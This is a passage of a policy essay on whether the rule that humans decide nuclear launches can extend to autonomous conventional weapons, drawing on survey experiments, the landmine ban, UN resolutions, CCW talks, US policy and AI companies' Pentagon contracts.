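Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether the American public shares this aversion in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Participants read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Either attack would kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers varied the attacks' chances of success. When both had a 90 percent chance, about 19 percent of participants preferred the nuclear attack. When the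 conventional attack's chance fell to 70 percent, almost 40 percent preferred the nuclear one, and at 45 percent just over half did. Press and his colleagues concluded that most people were weighing consequences rather than following an absolute prohibition.

Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, the United States was in a ground war in Iran and could either keep fighting and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56 percent of participants preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent when it would kill two million.

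These results suggest that the public does not find nuclear use unthinkable, but the first experiment still shows a substantial aversion to it. Participants split about evenly when the nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed, so the typical participant would have accepted half the chance of destroying the laboratory to avoid using a nuclear weapon.

Survey participants also aren't responsible for the consequences of their choices, and both scenarios offered them only two options. People closer to power may be more reluctant. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined records of war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972, and found them very hesitant to use nuclear weapons even in desperate positions. War games aren't real decisions either, but the players knew more about the subject and had to answer to colleagues. If the taboo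 restrains anyone, it may mainly restrain the few who have the power to use nuclear weapons.

### Could one norm have produced the other?

Presidential control of nuclear weapons is older than the taboo. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall passed on the instruction that the next bomb was not to be dropped on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. According to Tannenwald, the taboo took years to develop, so it can't have created the practice of reserving the decision for the president.

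But Truman was taking the decision away from generals, and no machine could have made it. The historical record gives little support to the idea that the taboo shaped the later refusal to let machines decide. Eisenhower loosened central control in the 1950s, when the taboo was weak, as this idea predicts, but the Soviet Union automated most of Perimeter in the 1980s, when the taboo was probably much stronger. Two governments in different circumstances can't settle the question, especially since Soviet leaders planned to use Perimeter only after an enemy had broken the taboo.

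The influence may also have run the other way. Keeping the decision with one person made it easier for a tradition of non-use to develop. If hundreds of officers in the Korean War had been free to use nuclear weapons, any one officer could have ended the practice of non-use. Yet a state could have either norm without the other, and both probably grew partly from horror at what the weapons do.

### Attitudes to autonomous weapons

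If people also object to machines deciding to kill with ordinary weapons, the rule of human control might spread without the nuclear taboo. In a late 2020 Ipsos survey across 28 countries, 61 percent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported it. The campaign that commissioned the poll wants to ban such weapons, but the gap is large.

Michael Horowitz suspected that such polls asked about the weapons without giving any context. For *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), he ran two experiments with Americans. Participants who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons became significantly more supportive of the United States developing them too. Participants were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

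In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka studied why people oppose autonomous weapons. They asked Americans about attacks by autonomous and human-operated drones, and varied the risk that each would hit the wrong target. Opinions depended heavily on which drone was more error-prone. The researchers found only limited evidence that people opposed autonomous weapons because they thought being killed by a machine was undignified.

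Aversion to autonomous weapons, like aversion to nuclear weapons, weakens when the weapon works better than the alternative. But engineers can make a drone's software more accurate every year, while a more accurate nuclear missile still carries a nuclear warhead. An aversion based on fear of mistakes may therefore fade as the technology improves. News of rivals' weapons could weaken it further. In November 2026, for example, North Korea boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026).

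### Landmines

Landmines are very simple autonomous weapons that armies have used for more than a century. A soldier decides where to bury a mine, and months later it explodes when someone steps on it, whether that person is an enemy soldier or a child. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines bans those that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not similar devices that a soldier sets off by command after seeing the target. Campaigners mainly argued that mines kill and maim civilians, often long after a war, but the distinction they drew is close to a rule of human control.

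Governments negotiated the mine ban convention because an earlier attempt at a ban had failed. That attempt took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with particularly cruel or indiscriminate effects. CCW members decide by consensus, and in 1996 they agreed only to limit mines. Canada then invited the governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty 14 months later. More than 160 states eventually joined, and together they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

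Giving up mines required little sacrifice from most members until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made countries bordering Russia want them again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, and all five had left by February 2026. A state at war can't complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations instead. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* notes that the convention does not permit suspension.

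This is good evidence for the competitive argument, because the states that left the convention were the ones most afraid of losing a war. It isn't conclusive, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed. In December 2025, 159 states voted for a UN resolution supporting the convention, and only Russia voted against. The rule survived in most of the world but was weakest where armies had the most use for the weapon.

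### Why nuclear powers opposed a rule they accept

The first attempt to get all states to endorse the nuclear rule came in the same session, when Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command. The General Assembly passed it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

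In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI in these systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by itself, and to report voluntarily on how they put this into practice. Compliance would have placed little burden on states, because UN resolutions of this kind are not legally binding and Mexico had told the drafting committee that it was proposing no new mechanism or process, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

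France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given also on behalf of Britain and the United States, raised a single objection to the resolution, that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence, the three governments repeated their promise of human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions. Their objection is accurate in a limited sense, since the resolution mentions opportunities to use AI in verifying disarmament but none in early warning or command. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American ones for protection, abstained for a similar reason.

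Other governments had different objections. Writing for RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani report that Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution failed to address risks outside command systems or account for how much nuclear powers differ in what they disclose.

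The resolution also covers more than some nuclear powers have promised. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the resolution covers entire command systems, including the software that processes warnings. That could explain China's abstention. It explains the votes of Britain, France and the United States less well, because their own wording is nearly as broad. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct, even from a non-binding text. On that view, these governments accept the rule as long as they decide for themselves what it requires.

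Mexico had made concessions to win over the nuclear powers. After the vote, Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that these states had "still elected to turn their back", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favor but said the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons. A rule about who may launch these weapons can sound like permission to launch them, and Zimbabwe (2025) stressed that its vote was not a license for any use.

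### Autonomous weapons at the UN

On the day the nuclear resolution passed, a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons did much better, with 164 votes to 6 and 7 abstentions. It did so even though several governments are building weapons that could choose their own targets, while none is known to want a machine to launch its nuclear weapons. Members of the Assembly were voting on the specific texts, and the one on autonomous weapons only called on states to complete the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". Few governments outside the group with advanced weapons programs had a reason to object to that.

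Support for the resolution on autonomous weapons held up when a new version urged states to negotiate rules. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the earlier text in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It approved the new one on October 29, 2026, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the new text, and China abstained. France, which had opposed the nuclear resolution, was one of 50 countries that called human control over the use of force "urgent" that month.

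The American position is partly about the UN's role. In 2024 the United States voted for a general resolution on military AI. A year later it voted against a similar one, saying that it risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A government can oppose such a regime and still want people, not AI, to make decisions about force.

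The Arms Control Association reports that Russia calls human control an important limit on military AI but opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. This objection is convenient for a country that wants to avoid restrictions, but such phrases really are hard to apply. Providence gives the example of an American air-to-air missile from 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, and the missile flies to the expected area, finds the target with its own radar and calculates how to hit it. Whether a human is in the loop depends on whether one means the decision to fire or the last part of the flight.

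### The Geneva conference

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discussed autonomous weapons at a review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. A group of experts had spent three years on a draft, and by September more than 70 states had accepted it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to ban autonomous weapons that attack people directly or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. Excélsior reports that campaigners and the Red Cross wanted a year of negotiations, while the United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

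Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the conference to open negotiations on a rulebook. They failed because the 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The members agreed instead to spend two years developing an instrument, and experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had backed regulation and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

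Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", and the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because governments have moved from discussing elements of an agreement to writing one but have not promised to be bound by it.

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate without the countries that object, as states did with landmines. They would finish sooner and could write stricter rules, but some of the world's largest makers of these weapons would probably stay out. Some of the largest makers of mines also stayed out of the landmine treaty, but members that gave up mines could still defend their borders with artillery and troops. A state might find it harder to give up weapons that shoot faster than people can if its neighbors had them.

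### What Trump and Xi agreed

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made the broadest recent statement of the rule outside the UN. On November 20, 2026, after Donald Trump had met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions. "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", he said, using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters story on AsiaOne, 2026).

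No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, VOA reported. That makes it weaker than the 2024 agreement, for which both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. The only wording of the new understanding comes from Bessent, so it is unclear what Beijing thinks it agreed to. In its November 2025 white paper, China called for human control of all relevant weapon systems, which is compatible with his description. But it abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution three weeks before the talks. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French analyst quoted by Excélsior, says that China favors binding rules "when conditions have matured" and calls its ambiguity calculated.

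Bessent's statements set different limits. He said people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, which would seem to rule out a ship's gun in automatic mode. He also said no major operation should begin without a human being involved. A government would satisfy that second limit if its leader ordered a war and software then chose all 13,000 targets. Neither statement specifies what a person has to do to count as involved.

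The two governments could plausibly agree to the narrower version because their leaders want to decide on war themselves anyway, but for the same reason it would change little. It would do more if they listed the actions they regard as major and included some that commanders might be tempted to automate, such as conventional strikes on missile launchers or attacks on warning satellites. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without such limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

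### American rules, bills and contracts

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Its current version, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not ban them or require a human in the loop, but designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Providence points out that the directive does not say what level is appropriate. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts several kinds, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against missile attacks too fast or too large for people to handle.

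This policy regulates the weapon and the people who approve it, but not each decision to fire. It could also satisfy Bessent's understanding without any change, if a commander who activates a weapon counts as a human being involved. The military has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Creating the command doesn't itself hand any decision to a machine, but its officers will have professional reasons to argue for more autonomy.

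Congress could turn the policy into law. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House proposed a ban on using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control. Congress eventually passed the milder statement of policy described earlier, in the defense act for 2025. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would extend the idea to conventional weapons. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons and from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

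AI developers have tried to set their own limits through contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary could exploit. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

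OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The language OpenAI published says its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not generally require a person to approve each attack, this clause may rule out little that the Pentagon would otherwise have done. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, which would make it hard to put them inside a weapon that must work without a connection. This limit does not cover software that selects targets at headquarters.

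The dispute resembles the competitive argument, with companies in place of states. A supplier that insisted on human control risked losing its customer to a competitor with looser terms. Congress could remove that pressure within the United States by applying the same limit to every supplier, but it could not impose that limit on China.

### What makes a rule easy to copy

Governments have extended rules of this kind to conventional weapons before, so the nuclear taboo isn't essential to them. Besides the landmine convention, there is a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which CCW members adopted before armies had used such lasers widely. It seems to help if governments can define the decision or weapon, if they give up little by obeying the rule, and if others have some way to check that they obey it.

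| Rule | Clear definition | Cost of obeying | Outside checks | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blinding lasers | Yes | Very low | Hardly any | Mostly holds |
| No anti-personnel mines | Yes | Low until a state fears invasion | Reports, and mines in the ground | Most members stayed, five left |
| A person orders each nuclear launch | Yes, for the final order | Low for states whose forces would survive an attack | None | No known violation |
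| A person approves each conventional attack | Disputed | High against fast or numerous targets | Few | No agreement |

Whether a weapons ban holds appears to depend most on how much military capability states give up by obeying it. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, but it has mostly held because armies can fight well without these weapons. Estonia and Poland left the mine convention once they feared an invasion, even though it has far better reporting. Better checks can reassure a state that its rival is also obeying, but only if the rival has joined.

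A vague rule is also harder for states to accept, because generals have to assume it might forbid something the army needs and will advise against signing. A ban on "autonomous weapons" could cover a ship's defensive gun, so navies have reason to resist it. A rule that only a person may order a strike on another country's territory would allow that gun but still forbid automatic counterfire across a border, which could start a war by mistake.

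Checking is the hardest condition to meet, because a drone can look the same whether a person or its software chose the target. Armed forces could keep a secure record of who approved each attack, when, and what information they had. A rival would rarely see it, but a parliament, a court or an investigator could ask for it after an attack hit a school or an airliner. If the record showed 300 approvals in an hour, it would be implausible that a person had judged each one.
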